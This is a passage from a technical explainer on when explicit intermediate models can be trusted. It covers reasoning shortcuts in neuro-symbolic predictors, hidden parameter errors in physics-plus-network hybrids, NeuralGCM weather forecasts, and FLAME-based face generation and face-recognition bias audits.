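They prove that deciding whether only one assignment fits is coNP-complete, so large sets of rules may be hard to check. But on eight benchmarks, their program took about half a second or less, with a limit of 10,000 alternatives. It found between 1 and 35 shortcuts in four tasks involving digits and reached the limit in two driving tasks with 21 outputs each. The driving counts may be too high because they come from a few synthetic examples, and a full training set could rule out some alternatives.

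The program can also remove shortcuts by fixing outputs to their correct symbols one at a time. For BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, it had to fix all 21 outputs. For the other driving task, the paper reports that the program did not succeed within the limit of 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the method as described, because each round fixes a new output and there are only 21.

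### Shortcuts in trained systems

A count shows which errors are possible, but training might still find the right meanings. Early evidence that training often fails to do this came from neural module networks. These networks answer a question by chaining small networks named after operations such as "find" and "count". In 2018, Ronghang Hu and colleagues built a version that runs all the modules at each step, with a controller that sets how much each one contributes. This lets training adjust the whole chain from answers alone.

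In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules in such networks do what their names imply. They used two sets of multi-step reasoning problems, one about pairs of photographs and one about passages of text. The modules' outputs differed from the expected ones, so the named steps did not faithfully explain the answers. This is unsurprising if training rewards only the final answer, because "find" can then do part of the counting as long as "count" makes up for it.

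Marconato and colleagues describe a more recent, related problem in language models. When prompted to produce symbols and a program that uses them, some models reach high accuracy even though their symbols are poorly grounded.

Neuro-symbolic predictors can make severe errors. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained DeepProbLog on the sums of a restricted set of digit pairs. It identified 8% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing.

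*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used 4 × 4 Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid. Renaming the four digits in any of the 24 possible ways does not change whether a board is valid. Two methods given no labelled digits judged about 75% of the boards correctly but identified only 27% and 32% of the digits, compared with 25% for guessing.

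The same two methods also learned digit sums from pairs in which both digits were odd or both were even. On test pairs with one odd and one even digit, the methods got at most about 5% of the sums right. An auditor could have detected this failure without digit labels by testing new combinations. By contrast, testing new Sudoku boards would not reveal a consistent renaming of the digits.

### What the remedies cost

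Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of them, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer labels or none.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia needed one labelled image per digit. Their network converts each image into a point in an abstract space, and the labelled image's point becomes the prototype of its digit. For a new image, the probability of each digit is proportional to exp(−r²), where r is the distance to that digit's prototype. If the only candidates are "4", with an r² of 1, and "9", with an r² of 3, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Each adjustment to the network during training on the sums therefore depends on the image's resemblance to the labelled examples as well as on the rule.

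They compared this with three other remedies on the restricted digit sums. The first makes the network reconstruct the image from its symbols, the second encourages it to spread its predictions over all the symbols, and the third provides labels for every 4 and every 9 in the training set. The table gives F1 scores for the digits, where 1 means the system identified all of them correctly. Logic Tensor Networks are another type of predictor, in which rules can be partly true.

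| Remedy | Digit labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spreading predictions | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for two digits | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Those three together | Every 4 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | Ten images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

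Reconstruction penalises a network that gives two different digits the same symbol. It has no effect on the wrong assignment in the first example, where the digits have distinct but incorrect symbols.

The prototypes also worked on scenes of coloured shapes, raising DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94. Ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images and altered copies of them reached 0.91, so most of the gain came from having the labels. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labels and to 0.42 when two had none.

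Dashcam images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them with 21 yes-or-no values each. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied by about 0.15 between runs, so this small gain is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on these images, including direct labelling, and none prevented all the shortcuts.

Prototypes can fail on simple digits too. Galván-López and colleagues ran the semantic-loss version ten times and got an average digit accuracy of 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The original paper reported 98%. They attribute the variation to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. Their version starts from a stored list of symbol combinations the rules allow and gives more weight to those that match the prototypes. It averaged 96%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and also needed only one labelled image per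 digit.

#### More answers or better rules

Engineers can also train the network on several tasks that share the same symbols. If each pair of digits in the first example comes with its product as well as its sum, the 60 possible assignments shrink to four. Marconato and colleagues say that only the correct one remains, but the network can still swap the 4 with the 5, and the 2 with the 3, because neither sums nor products depend on order. A third answer, stating whether the first digit is larger than the second, rules out these swaps. People then have to supply three answers for each example, but they don't have to label the digits. For the car, recordings of ambulances that pass red lights but stop for pedestrians could help the network tell the two apart.

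Sometimes an additional rule is enough. If engineers specify that a red and a green light never appear together, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will violate the rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. Adding the rule requires no labels, but an expert must notice the ambiguity, and the training data must include such scenes. This approach also can't be used for arithmetic, because an additional rule would change what addition means.

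#### Ensembles that admit uncertainty

If these remedies are too expensive or leave some shortcuts in place, the system can at least indicate which symbols are doubtful. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains several networks on the same answers while favouring different meanings for the symbols. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. Given an image of a pedestrian, one network may report a pedestrian and another a red light, so the average probability is 50% for each. All the networks must recognise green lights correctly, so the average for that symbol stays close to certainty.

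The answer also stays correct as long as the system averages whole combinations of symbols, because both networks output "stop". If the system instead treated the two 50% probabilities as independent, it would assign a 25% chance to a clear road and only a 75% chance to stopping.

Ensembles need no symbol labels, but they multiply the computation needed for training and do not resolve the ambiguity. They may be most useful for showing people which symbols to label, and in experiments they did this better than standard selection methods. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all make the same mistake.

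### What an auditor can conclude from a valid derivation

Suppose an auditor checks the derivation "there is a red light, so the car must stop" and finds no error. In a system like DeepProbLog, this shows that the answer follows from the symbols and that no side channel produced it, but it is no evidence that there was a red light. Formal verification has the same limitation. A program could prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is on, and the proof would be correct even for the network that swaps the symbols for pedestrians and red lights.

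Accurate answers can be evidence that the symbols are correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the rules. If only one assignment fits the training data and the answers are nearly perfect, the auditor has good reason to trust the symbols on similar inputs. If 27 assignments fit, accurate answers do not favour the correct one over the other 26. The auditor can still vouch for the answers, as long as the rules and the kinds of input stay the same. Marconato and colleagues consider such a system usable when people need only accurate answers that comply with the rules.

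Letting an operator correct individual symbols in such a system would be unsafe, as it was in the car with doubled speeds. In the first digit example, changing the reported 3 to the true 4 changes the answer from 9, which is correct, to 10. Reusing the network under new rules calls for the same caution. Before allowing either, the auditor should compare the symbols with a labelled sample that includes cases the rules treat alike, such as a pedestrian with no red light and a red light with no pedestrian.

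## Physics equations with a learned correction

The logical rules in the systems above were complete, so correct symbols always led to a correct answer. Physics equations usually leave something out, such as friction or processes too small to simulate. A hybrid model keeps the equation and adds a neural network that learns what the equation omits. The equation has a few adjustable parameters with physical meanings, such as the strength of gravity, and training fits these parameters and the network's weights at the same time. The equation is the explicit intermediate model, and the network is a side channel.

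People build hybrids mainly because they predict well. Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis (2025), in *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics*, trained models to turn simulations from an incomplete equation into realistic ones. On a pendulum, their hybrid had a normalised error of 0.010, compared with 0.089 for a network trained in the same way without the equation. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) reports that a hybrid's prediction error on data from a real vehicle was about 31% lower than that of the physics alone. The explicit model can therefore improve accuracy here, whereas the bird classifiers lost accuracy when they had to go through named concepts. It is harder to tell whether the physical parameters still represent the quantities they are named after.

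### A wrong constant behind perfect predictions

Take a pendulum on a rod one metre long, where θ is its angle from the vertical in radians. Without friction, its angular acceleration is −9.8 sin θ. Suppose the designers know the form of this equation but not the constant, so they write

acceleration = −a sin θ + n(θ)

where n is a neural network. Training might settle on a = 2.0, with the network supplying −7.8 sin θ. The two parts add up to exactly −9.8 sin θ, so the model predicts every swing perfectly, including swings it never saw in training. But anyone who reads a as the strength of gravity gets about a fifth of the true value.

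*Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2022) proves a general version of this. If the network is flexible enough to approximate any function, then every value of the physical parameters can reach practically the same training error, because the network can correct for whatever error the physics equations leave. Engineers therefore cannot identify the right value from prediction error alone, however much data they collect.

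The fault shows up when an engineer changes a to 1.62, the Moon's gravity, to predict how the same pendulum would swing there. The network still adds −7.8 sin θ, which makes the total −9.42 sin θ. A small swing takes 2π/√k seconds, where k is the size of the total coefficient, so the model predicts about 2.0 seconds instead of the true 4.9.

This also happens in trained models. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, simulated two chemicals that spread and react. They gave a hybrid model the complete equation, so its network had nothing to add. When they trained the equation's parameters and the network together without restricting the network, the parameters were still off by 25% on average. Penalizing the network's contribution reduced the error to 0.1%.

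### Keeping the correction small

That penalty is the standard remedy. Among all the combinations that fit the data, Yin and colleagues look for the one with the smallest correction, measured by its average squared size over the states in the training data. For the pendulum, any combination that fits must have n = (a − 9.8) sin θ, which disappears only when a is 9.8. In practice, training minimises

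size of the correction + λ × prediction error

and keeps raising λ for as long as the predictions are off. (Here λ weights the prediction error, whereas in the concept models it weighted the error of the named variables.)

They tested this on three simulated systems, each time leaving something out of the equation. The table shows the average error in the physical parameters.

| System | Missing from the equation | Equation alone | With a penalised correction |
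|---|---|---|---|
| Two reacting chemicals | The reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Waves | Damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

The equation alone does badly because training can adjust only its parameters. If the pendulum slows down and the equation has no friction term, training distorts the period to reduce the mismatch. When a network accounts for the friction, the period can stay closer to its true value. An engineer can also use the size of the correction as a rough measure of how much the equation leaves out. In the pendulum experiment, the correction shrank from 132 to 8.5 when Yin and colleagues added friction to the equation.

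The penalty does not always recover the true constant. Yin and colleagues prove that under mild conditions there is exactly one smallest correction, and that the corresponding physics part is the member of the equation's family closest to the complete dynamics, which include whatever the equation omits. If the omitted part resembles the known part, the value of the physical parameter partly reflects both.

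Suppose a weak spring also pulls the pendulum towards the vertical and adds −0.5θ to its acceleration. The designers do not know about the spring. To fit the data, the network must now supply

n = (a − 9.8) sin θ − 0.5θ

and the average of n² is smallest when

a = 9.8 + 0.5 × mean(θ sin θ) / mean(sin² θ)

For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the ratio is about 1, a comes out at about 10.3, and the correction nearly vanishes. At an angle of 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, the spring contributes −0.1 to the acceleration, but the network supplies only about −0.0007. An engineer who relied on the size of the correction would conclude that the equation was complete. Larger swings would reveal that something was missing, since θ and sin θ differ more at wide angles, but the value of a would still be wrong. If the angles in the data are spread evenly up to 90 degrees on either side, the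 penalty leads to a value of about 10.4.

The error matters again when someone changes *a*. Setting *a* to 1.62 for the Moon removes the spring's effect along with the Earth's gravity, so the model predicts a swing of 4.9 seconds instead of 4.3.

Friction causes less trouble because it depends on the velocity. Over a full swing, the pendulum spends about as long moving away from the vertical as moving towards it, so friction has little overlap with sin θ. The overlap is not quite zero when the swing is dying down, which may account for part of the 4% error in the table.

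#### A penalty on fine-tuning instead of size

Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, measured a failure of this kind by simulating an oscillator whose force has a linear and a cubic term and giving the hybrid model only the linear one. The two terms overlap because a displacement and its cube always have the same sign. The error in the linear constant was 0.187 with the size penalty and 0.013 with Takeishi's own method.

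His method assumes that a network must be finely tuned to compensate for a wrong constant. At each training step, the program finds the small change to the network's weights that would increase the prediction error most, then adjusts the model to reduce the error with that change applied. This favours solutions that still work when the weights shift a little. The program doesn't disturb the physical parameters in this way, because the engineers want to avoid constants that can vary without affecting the predictions.

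Neither method is always better. On a pendulum with friction, the size penalty gave an estimate of the constant that was about ten times more accurate, but its predictions were about five times worse. For measurements from a real wind tunnel, where the true constant is unknown, Takeishi compared the estimates with a published value. The error was 0.70 with no remedy, 0.044 with a version of the size penalty and 0.019 with the best version of the new method. He acknowledges that his method does not guarantee the correct parameters either, and that nobody has a general theory of when a hybrid's parameters can be recovered.

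No training method could separate the spring's pull from gravity's in the pendulum example, because when the swings are small, the recordings are the same to within measurement error whether the extra pull comes from a spring or from stronger gravity. The engineers would have to measure something else, for example by detaching the spring or testing it separately.

### Before or after the equation

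The pendulum model adds its two parts together, but designers can also connect them in sequence, and the order matters. Takeishi and Kalousis distinguish a network that comes after the physics from one that comes before it:

- network after physics: output = network(physics(x), x)
- network before physics: output = physics(network(x), x)

In the first arrangement, the network receives both the original input and the result of the equation. Suppose the equation calculates a pendulum's path, and the network draws a video from that path and the first frame. The network could learn to draw the whole video from the first frame alone, and then changing gravity in the equation would not change the video. Singh and colleagues warn that an expressive network in this position may bypass or override the physics. The network's contribution is also harder to measure, because there is no separate correction.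 One solution is to penalise the difference between the full prediction and a prediction from the physics alone, but engineers must design the physics-only version for each model.

In the second arrangement, a network could estimate the pendulum's angle and speed from the first few frames, and the equation would then calculate the path. Every prediction must pass through the equation, so the network cannot make it irrelevant.

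The values can still be false, as they were in the car with doubled speeds. The equation uses only the ratio of gravity g to rod length L, so if the network estimates both, doubling them leaves every path unchanged. The arrangement also handles missing physics poorly. If the equation leaves out friction, the network can account for it only by distorting the values it passes on, much as the braking network passed on too high a speed on a wet road. Designers who know their equation is incomplete therefore have a reason to accept the riskier order, or to add the two parts together as in the pendulum.

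### Examining the penalty after training

A model trained with a penalty gives a single value for each physical parameter, with no indication of how strongly the penalty favoured that value over others. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore postpone the choice. For the pendulum, their procedure would work as follows:

1. At each training step, the program draws a at random from a plausible range, say 0 to 20, and gives it to the network as an extra input.
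2. The network learns to supply the right correction for every a, which here is (a − 9.8) sin θ.
3. After training, the engineers calculate the size of the correction for each a and plot it. The plot is a parabola with its lowest point at 9.8.

Because the trained model works for any a, the engineers can plot several penalties without retraining it. With two parameters, the plot is a two-dimensional map.

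In one experiment, Takeishi and Kalousis used real measurements of algae and the microscopic animals that eat them. The physics part was a standard pair of predator-prey equations with four parameters. The size penalty seemed to have a minimum for three of them but was almost flat for the growth rate of the algae. Takeishi and Kalousis advise against interpreting that parameter, though ordinary training would still have produced a value for it.

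On simulated chemicals, the size penalty was not lowest at the true parameters. Multiplying the size by a measure of the correlation between the two parts produced several low points, one of them at the true values. Takeishi and Kalousis do not recommend this combination, because in real use nobody would know which low point was the true one.

The plot shows how strongly a penalty favors one value, but that value can still be wrong. Their example uses data from sin x + cos x, with a sin(x + c) as the physics part. The size penalty selects a = √2 and c = π/4, because √2 sin(x + π/4) equals the whole sum and leaves nothing for the network. Someone who regards sin x as the physics and cos x as the missing part would want a = 1 and c = 0. Similarly, the plot for the pendulum with the spring would have a clear minimum at 10.3.

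### What more varied recordings can settle

A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2024), Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues studied identifiability in hybrids that must infer a system's parameters from a recording. They used a pendulum with friction and a periodic external push. The hybrid inferred one named value, for the part of the equation it was given, and several unnamed values that represented the friction and the strength and frequency of the push.

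Existing theory implied that data cannot determine the unnamed values in an ordinary model of this type. These values can always be scrambled without changing their overall distribution, and a flexible network can learn to undo the scrambling, so the predictions stay the same. This argument does not apply to the named value, because a fixed equation cannot undo a scrambled parameter. Ye and colleagues point out that the flexible network may still dominate the equation during training, as in the first pendulum example.

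Their solution is to group the recordings by pendulum, so that the model uses several recordings of one pendulum to help account for another recording of it. They prove that under certain conditions this determines the unnamed values up to a linear transformation, provided the data include enough different pendulums. With three unnamed values, each following a normal distribution, the minimum is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 pendulums. In their experiments, the correlation between the recovered and true values passed 0.85 at seven pendulums and levelled off from eight.

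The table compares the mean squared errors of their model and two earlier hybrids on the simulated pendulum. The first hybrid uses the penalty from Yin and colleagues and adds a network to infer the parameters.

| Hybrid | Named parameter | Reproducing the recording | Predicting from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | 0.070 | 0.052 | 2.37 |
| Penalty on departures from physics | 0.041 | 0.027 | 1.74 |
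| Grouped recordings | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.069 |

All three reproduced the recordings reasonably well, but only the last could use the inferred values to predict the same pendulum from a different starting position. The others' errors on that test were at least 25 times as large. The pattern was similar for videos of a real double pendulum, whose true parameters were unknown. Ye and colleagues suggest using predictions from new starting positions as a substitute test in such cases.

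This test is useful, but it would not catch the model with a = 2.0, which predicts correctly from every starting position. The theorem doesn't cover that case either, since it concerns the unnamed values. Varying something that affects only the physics part would help. On a rod of length L, gravity contributes −(g/L) sin θ. Suppose the engineers record rods of one and two metres and enter each length in the equation but do not give it to the network. If g = 2.0 and the network outputs −7.8 sin θ, the total for the two-metre rod would be −8.8 sin θ instead of the correct −4.9 sin θ. Only g = 9.8 with no correction fits both rods.

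### Networks that start as a known algorithm

Designers can also build a network that carries out a known algorithm and then train it, instead of attaching a network to an equation. The network's layout still matches the algorithm's steps after training, but the numbers inside may no longer match what those steps require. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls this the algorithmic alignment gap.

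They studied it with images of textures. Their starting algorithm applies a set of wavelets, small wave-like filters that each respond to detail of a certain size and direction, and averages the responses over the image. They set a network's initial weights so that it computed exactly this, and added a simple classifier at the end. During training they penalised the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, with a strength λ of 0, 0.1 or 1. The penalty discourages the weights from moving but sets no hard limit.

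The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after training on all the available data.

| Network | Described textures | Satellite images | Materials | SuroTex textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, only the classifier trained | 35.4 | 87.1 | 40.6 | 94.6 |
| Penalty of 1 | 40.8 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 97.6 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 42.3 | 93.2 | 53.3 | 98.0 |
| No penalty | 43.3 | 94.5 | 57.2 | 98.9 |
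| Random start, no penalty | 34.1 | 92.0 | 55.4 | 98.8 |

The strongest penalty lowered scores by between 1 and 7 percentage points compared with free training from the same start. The drop was largest on photographs of materials, which least resemble the textures the algorithm was meant for. A rival design that kept the wavelets fixed and added other learned layers scored 69.6% on those photographs, so the constraint reduced performance considerably on that task. Starting from the algorithm helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the described textures, all three versions that started from it scored about 19%, compared with 11% for the random start.

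Zhang and colleagues tested whether the filters were still wavelets, first by checking that each filter's values averaged to zero, as a wavelet's must. The filters of the randomly started network clearly failed. The averages of those that had started as wavelets stayed much closer to zero, especially with the penalty, although the worst ones drifted as the amount of training data grew. They then found the wavelet of the original type that best matched each filter. With a penalty of 1, its direction, frequency and width had hardly changed, but without a penalty they had shifted considerably on three of the four collections.

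Free training therefore weakened the interpretation without erasing it, and the penalty preserved most of it. But these checks cover only the filters, and training also let the network combine information across channels in ways the original algorithm did not. An auditor asking why an image was classified as brick, for example, would still have to test whether the classification depends on the texture measurements the filters are supposed to provide.

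### Weather forecasts from equations and a network

The largest test of a hybrid so far is in weather forecasting. Conventional forecasts come from general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations for the flow of air and heat from one moment to the next. Clouds, rain and radiation involve processes smaller than a grid cell, so forecasters represent them with approximate, hand-tuned formulas. Fully learned models predict the weather without these equations, using patterns learned from about 40 years of records.

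NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, developed mainly at Google, keeps the equations for the large-scale flow and replaces the hand-tuned formulas with a neural network. A forecast proceeds in four steps:

1. An encoder converts the observed weather into the variables of the equations, which are two measures of the wind's motion, temperature, surface pressure, and water as vapour, ice and cloud droplets.
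2. The solver calculates how fast the large-scale flow is changing each variable.
3. The network takes one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time and calculates how fast small-scale processes are changing the same variables in that column.
4. The program adds the two rates together, moves the weather forward a short time and repeats the calculation. At the end, a decoder converts the result back into an ordinary forecast.

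Steps 2 to 4 have the same form as the pendulum model, with a physics term and a learned term that add up to the total change.

In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into a finished weather model, which often made the simulation unstable or let it drift. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a differentiable solver so that they could train the network end to end. They compared whole forecasts with the recorded weather and adjusted the network through hundreds of solver steps, starting with 6-hour forecasts and working up to 5 days. The flow equations stay fixed, so training cannot shift their constants as it shifted the constant *a* in the pendulum.

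#### Scores against the alternatives

Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with the conventional models of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and two fully learned models, GraphCast and Pangu. They used 732 forecasts from 2020, a year that none of the learned models had trained on. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors, and which was better depended on the variable.

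For longer periods, forecasters prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. NeuralGCM's ensemble used a grid eight times as coarse as ECMWF's but had lower errors for almost all variables and periods up to 15 days. GraphCast and Pangu produced only single forecasts.

Forecasts from NeuralGCM, the hybrid, also looked more like real weather than those of the fully learned models, which became blurry as they averaged over different possible outcomes. ECMWF's single forecast was sharper still. When the researchers trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on the following five years, GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test dates got further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's did not. This fits the idea that fixed equations help a model in unfamiliar conditions, though five years is a short test.

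A later version (*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, 2024) also learned from satellite measurements of rain and snow. It remained stable in simulations lasting decades and predicted precipitation much better than ECMWF's ensemble, although its coarse grid limits its immediate use in forecasting. The developers trained several copies from different random starting points and kept the most stable one, so the equations did not guarantee this stability. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied NeuralGCM to forecasts of whole cyclone seasons.

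Fully learned models have also improved much since the 2023 comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, whose ensemble forecasts beat ECMWF's on most measures. ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside its conventional one in 2025, and by 2026 fully learned models were an established part of professional forecasting. The 2020 scores are therefore a poor guide to how NeuralGCM would rank today, and accuracy alone is no longer an obvious reason to choose a hybrid.

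#### What forecasters can check

NeuralGCM's remaining advantage for an overseer is that it calculates transport and local processes separately. If the air over a region becomes drier, forecasters can look up how much of the change came from wind carrying moisture away and how much came from local processes such as rain. A fully learned model predicts the new humidity directly, without this breakdown.

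Kochkov and colleagues used the separation to calculate precipitation minus evaporation, which the model never predicts directly. Its average geographical pattern was very close to the recorded weather. The distribution of rates also matched outside the tropics, but within the tropics the model underestimated extreme events. The pendulum model with a = 2.0 would fail a grounding test like this one.

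Another test checks whether forecasts reproduce the near balance between the forces that drive large-scale winds away from the equator. NeuralGCM did this better than GraphCast, whose error grew as the forecast went on, and ECMWF's conventional model did slightly better than both. The test can be run on any forecast without access to the model's internal steps, so a good result is evidence of realistic output but not of a meaningful intermediate model.

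The breakdown in NeuralGCM is coarser than in a conventional model, which has separate formulas for separate processes. NeuralGCM's network supplies one combined rate for each variable, so forecasters cannot tell a lack of rain from an excess of evaporation. The network may also describe more than local processes. In addition to data from the column itself, it receives information about how conditions change horizontally, because this improved the forecasts. It could use this information to correct the solver's errors in moving air and moisture, and such a correction would appear in the records as rain or evaporation. Researchers could check for this by comparing the network's rates with independent measurements of rain and evaporation in places where the solver is known to be inaccurate, such as over steep mountains.

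## 3D face models inside image and video generators

In face generation, the explicit intermediate model usually does less than the readable equations in NeuralGCM, which calculate a large part of the forecast. It describes the geometry of a head, and a neural network produces the picture. An operator can turn the head or open the mouth by changing a few numbers, as long as the network's output matches them.

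### An average face plus directions of variation

A 3D morphable model describes each face as an average face plus weighted changes. Blanz and Vetter built the first one from laser scans of 200 heads and presented it in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999). They matched the scans point by point, so that a given entry in every scan's list of coordinates marks the same feature, such as the tip of the nose. Egger, Smith and colleagues explain in *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019) that this matching makes it meaningful to add faces together. In earlier methods that averaged unmatched photographs, features faded in and out instead of moving.

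Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions in which the scanned faces differ most. A new face is

shape = S̄ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

colour = T̄ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …

where S̄ and T̄ are the average shape and colour, and each s and t is a direction of variation. The averages and directions stay fixed after the scanning, so the numbers a and b describe the individual face. Blanz and Vetter fitted the model to a single photograph, changed the numbers, and put the altered face back into the picture. They could make the person gain weight, lose weight, frown or smile.

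Most of the recent systems discussed here use FLAME, a head model from 2017 that has separate numbers for identity (β), pose (θ) and expression (ψ):

T_P = T + B_S(β) + B_P(θ) + B_E(ψ)

head = W(T_P, J(β), θ, 𝒲)

T is an average head made of 5,023 points. B_S adds the person's own head shape, B_E adds the expression, and B_P makes small corrections for the pose. J locates the joints, such as the neck and jaw, and W rotates the head around them by the angles in θ. The fixed weights 𝒲 set how far each joint moves each point. The full model uses 300 numbers for identity and 100 for expression. The pose angles are easy to interpret, but a single identity or expression number often mixes several changes, so it is harder to interpret than the group it belongs to.

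### From a photograph to the numbers

A program can find the face model's numbers for a photograph by guessing them, drawing the resulting face, comparing it with the photograph, adjusting the guess and repeating. Blanz and Vetter, in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*, did this under a wide range of lighting, including cast shadows and shine on the skin. Many current systems use a neural network to estimate the numbers directly or to guide this process.

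A good match does not guarantee correct numbers. Egger and colleagues list two ambiguities: a change in the camera can look like a change in face shape, and a change in the lighting can look like a change in skin colour. FLAME's formula also allows head shape to be confused with expression. If the corners of a person's mouth sit 2 mm higher than average, the program can produce the same face by recording 2 mm of head shape with a neutral expression or an average head with a slight smile. If it records the smile, anyone who later applies the person's expressions to someone else will add a permanent slight smile. Fitting a whole video with one shared set of identity numbers helps, because head shape stays the same while expression changes between frames.

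### Turning a head by 30 degrees

Suppose an operator wants to turn the head in a front-facing portrait by 30 degrees. A program fits FLAME to the portrait, adds 30 degrees to the head's rotation about the vertical axis, and leaves the shape parameters β and expression parameters ψ unchanged. If the outer corners of the eyes are 9 cm apart, they stay 9 cm apart on the 3D head, but from a distant camera the gap appears to shrink to 9 × cos 30°, or about 7.8 cm. The face model stores rotation and face shape in separate parameters, while a network that works only with pixels has to learn to tell a turned head from a narrow face.

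The generator must then produce an image that matches the turned head, including a cheek and an ear that the original portrait may not show. *Loki* (Navard and Lim, 2026), for example, converts the FLAME head into a map the size of the image. For each pixel on the face, the map gives the point of the face visible there and how far the expression has moved it. A pretrained image generator receives this map, along with features taken from the portrait for the person's appearance. During training, the portrait comes from a different moment of the video than the frames the generator must produce, so copying its expression does not help.

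Navard and Lim tested Loki by transferring one person's movements to a portrait of another. They fitted FLAME to both videos and compared how far the head had turned since the first frame. Loki's average error was 2.24 degrees. If the error were the same for a 30-degree turn, the head would typically land within a few degrees of the target, but the average covers all the movements in the test videos, and large turns are probably harder. In *FG-Portrait*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let users add their own changes to FLAME's pose and expression numbers, which is closer to the operator's edit. They show these edits in pictures but do not measure the error.

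By the usual measure, Loki preserved identity the least well of six systems. A face-recognition network compares the portrait with the output and gives a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. Loki scored 0.791. The highest score, 0.921, went to SadTalker, an older system driven by sound that followed the head movements less closely. Navard and Lim argue that the measure penalises systems for changing the pose and expression as instructed. One of their experiments supports this. When they supplied the same FLAME numbers as a plain list instead of a map, the generator followed them less well, with a head error of 3.44 degrees, but the identity score rose to 0.883.

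A generator can also achieve a low pose error without preserving identity. Xu and colleagues trained a version of their system that received the driving person's picture instead of the information from FLAME. Its pose error fell from 7.76 to 1.22 because it copied that person into the output. Evaluations therefore need both a pose score and an identity score.

### Testing face recognition one attribute at a time

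Separate controls also let researchers audit other AI systems. In an ordinary collection of photographs, faces seen from the side may also be in poorer light, so a tester cannot tell whether the angle or the lighting causes the errors. To avoid this problem, Adam Kortylewski and colleagues generated faces from a morphable model and measured how the recognition rate changed with a specific attribute (*Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, 2017).

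*Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition* (Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator of this kind, with separate settings for identity, head pose, lighting, expression and background. Its realistic lighting is based on 14,348 photographs. The faces look artificial, so results from them may not apply to real people, but some of what a network learns from them does carry over. A recognition network trained only on these faces correctly judged whether two real photographs showed the same person in 80.1% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Training on real photographs gave 94.1%, and training on generated faces followed by real ones gave 96.0%.

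Ruiz, Theobald and colleagues (2020), in *MorphGAN*, made the test images more realistic. They fitted FLAME to photographs of real people, changed one pose or expression number, and had a neural network redraw the person to match. They made 21 versions for each number and gave them to a recognition network that had learned 150 people from two photographs each. Turning the head reduced accuracy from over 80% to about 46%. Changing the mouth reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, and moving the eyebrows reduced it by about 2. If recognition networks in general are less accurate on turned heads, Loki's low identity score is also harder to interpret.

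In this audit, testers can mistake the generator's errors for errors by the recognition network. If a face redrawn at a wide angle no longer looks like the same person, the network correctly rejects it. Testers therefore need an independent judgement of who is in the picture.

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) asked people to judge whether pairs of generated faces showed the same person. They made the faces with an image generator that had learned its own internal space of faces, not with a morphable model, and trained classifiers to find directions in that space that changed race or gender. From 100 starting faces, they made versions for six groups, combining two genders with Black, East Asian and white faces. They varied pose, lighting, expression and age to produce 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs. Nine people rated each pair, and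 the average, after removing the two highest and two lowest ratings, served as the correct answer. Including ratings of single images, the study collected 555,000 human judgements.

All three recognition networks tested had their lowest errors on white faces. The other differences depended on the network and on what changed in the picture. For example, one network did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Pose and expression affected recognition more than age and lighting did.

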